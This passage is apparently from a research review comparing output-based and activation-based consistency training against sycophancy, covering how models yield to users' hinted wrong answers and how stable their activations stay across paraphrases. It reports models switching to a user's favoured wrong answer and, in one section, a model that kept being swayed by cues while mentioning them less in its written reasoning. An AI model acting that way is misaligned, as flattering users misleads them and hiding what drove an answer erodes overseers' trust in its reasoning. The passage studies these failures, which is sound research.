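where $p_{\text{clean}}$ is the plain question and $p_{\text{hint}}$ includes the user's opinion. The vector $h_{l,t}$ holds the activations after layer $l$ at position $t$ in the text, $h^0$ comes from the model before training, and $N$ is the number of terms. The sum covers only the text that both prompts share at the end. If the user says "I like answer A" before the question, that shared ending is the question itself.

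Even a perfect match would not guarantee the same answer. It would make the probabilities for the first word of the response the same, but the model can still attend to the hint when it produces the second word.

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues copied activations from the plain prompt into the run with the hint. Gemma 2 2B then avoided the hinted wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they copied activations at only one layer, the rate was 65%. The next table shows the same rate after each kind of training.

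| Model | Before | Output training | Activation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The two methods worked about equally well, but neither made the models invariant. Gemma 3 4B answers 66% of the plain questions correctly. If its errors are spread evenly across the three wrong options, it would pick the hinted one about 11% of the time even if it ignored the hint, and so would score about 89%.

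Irpan and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 4B with each method while tracking the other method's loss. Output training increased the distance between activations, and activation training hardly reduced the output loss. The two methods therefore changed the model in different ways, although they reduced sycophancy by similar amounts.

The distance appears to be the activation loss above, which uses the original model as its reference, so we can't conclude from it that output training left the model treating the two prompts differently inside. Suppose an activation was originally 0 for the plain prompt and 3 with the hint, and output training moves both to 5. The distance between the activation with the hint and the original plain activation rises from 3 to 5, although the trained model now treats the two prompts alike. Comparing the trained model's own activations for both prompts would avoid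 this problem. The output loss has a similar weakness, because it penalizes a response that reaches the same answer in different words.

### A repeat on five open models

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, repeated the comparison and found activation training far more effective. They measured how much a hint raised the rate at which models chose a wrong answer on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Averaged over five models, 95% of this increase remained after output training, but only 3% after activation training. In Gemma 3 4B, the hint raised the rate by 52.0 percentage points before training, 52.4 after output training and 0.1 after activation training.

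The conflict with Irpan and colleagues may come from differences in training. They searched for a good learning rate for each method, while Gautam and colleagues made one pass through 4,000 prompts and trained only small additions to the attention weights. Output training may have needed more than that.

Gautam and colleagues also tried matching attention weights and the activations inside the layers between attention steps. These two methods and activation training all shifted Gemma 3 4B's activations in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.75 in a middle layer. Output training shifted them in a nearly unrelated direction. Copying one layer's activations from the activation-trained model into the original recovered 78% of the improvement on questions where the original had followed the hint. However, output training had barely changed how this model responded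 to hints on MMLU, so the comparison cannot show what happens inside a model that output training does make invariant.

The invariance was also narrow. On another sycophancy test, where 50% would mean no sycophancy, the five models scored 88% to 94% before activation training and 74% to 88% after it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* likewise found no consistent evidence that one mechanism produces both factual sycophancy and related behaviour such as overpraising a user's work.

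### When a model stops mentioning the hint

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and output training changes that text too. Imran and colleagues looked at questions where adding a cue had switched the model's answer to the one the cue favoured. After output training, both of their models mentioned the cue less often on these questions. The method explains this, because the saved responses come from prompts without a cue and so never mention one.

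Some of these switches happen by chance. A model that picks an option half the time regardless of the cue would appear to switch towards it on 25% of questions, even though the cue had no influence for the model to mention. If training removed the cue's real influence, most of the remaining switches would be due to chance, so mentions would fall. But in GPT OSS 20B, mentions of untrained cues fell although the models switched about as often as before, so the cues apparently still influenced the answers but were mentioned less often in the written reasoning.

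Imran and colleagues' alternative rewards only the choice of answer, so the model can mention the cue without penalty. If a model picks the option the cue favours in 40% of responses with the cue and 5% without it, each response with that option receives a reward of −0.21 and every other response receives +0.14. Training with this reward reduced switching on untrained cues in both models and largely preserved mentions of the cue. The experiment did not measure activations, so it does not show whether the models' computation with and without the cue became more alike.

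### Activations across paraphrases

The most direct evidence on rewording comes from Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*. For each of 1,400 questions they wrote paraphrases and versions with a different meaning, and recorded how the activations of nine models changed. They then searched for directions $v$ with a large ratio

$$\frac{\text{average of } (v\cdot\Delta_{\text{meaning}})^2}{\text{average of } (v\cdot\Delta_{\text{paraphrase}})^2},$$

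where each $\Delta$ is the change in activations from the original question. Such directions respond to meaning but hardly to wording. They were clearest in the middle and late layers.

Next, they replaced the part of the activations along these directions with the corresponding part from another question. When that question was a paraphrase, the next-word prediction hardly changed (a KL divergence of 0.03 to 0.05). A question with an altered meaning gave 0.34 to 0.43, and an unrelated one about 0.98. The effect of paraphrases is small partly because the method selects directions along which paraphrases barely differ, although the test used new paraphrases. Swapping the remaining directions between paraphrases is more informative. This still changed the output noticeably, so the models had a stable component but also used information that varied with the wording.

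Findings from other studies differ on how stable the internal signals are. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) trained simple classifiers to read from a model's activations whether a statement is true. The classifiers became less accurate after superficial changes to the text, even for models that usually answer correctly. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a direction separated honest from dishonest models almost perfectly on the original questions, but its accuracy fell close to chance on paraphrases. However, a classifier trained on one wording may learn a signal specific to that wording and miss one that all wordings share. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) found more stability. It modelled how an instruction changes a model's activations, and in most layers the result largely carried over to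 three paraphrases of the instruction.

A small experiment in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) is the closest parallel to the rotated digits. It gave Llama-3.2-3B five wordings of a counting task whose correct answer was 10, and decoded the activations entering a late layer to see which number scored highest.

| Wording | Number before the late layer | Final answer |
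|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 10 |
| "List first" | 8 | 8 |
| "Simple" | 8 | 8 |

The model gave the same correct answer to the "how many" and "tally" wordings, but its internal states differed. For the original and "how many" wordings, it favoured the same number at that point but gave different answers. These results come from one model on one task, and the decoded number is only the most likely one at that layer, so the activations may be more similar than the table suggests.
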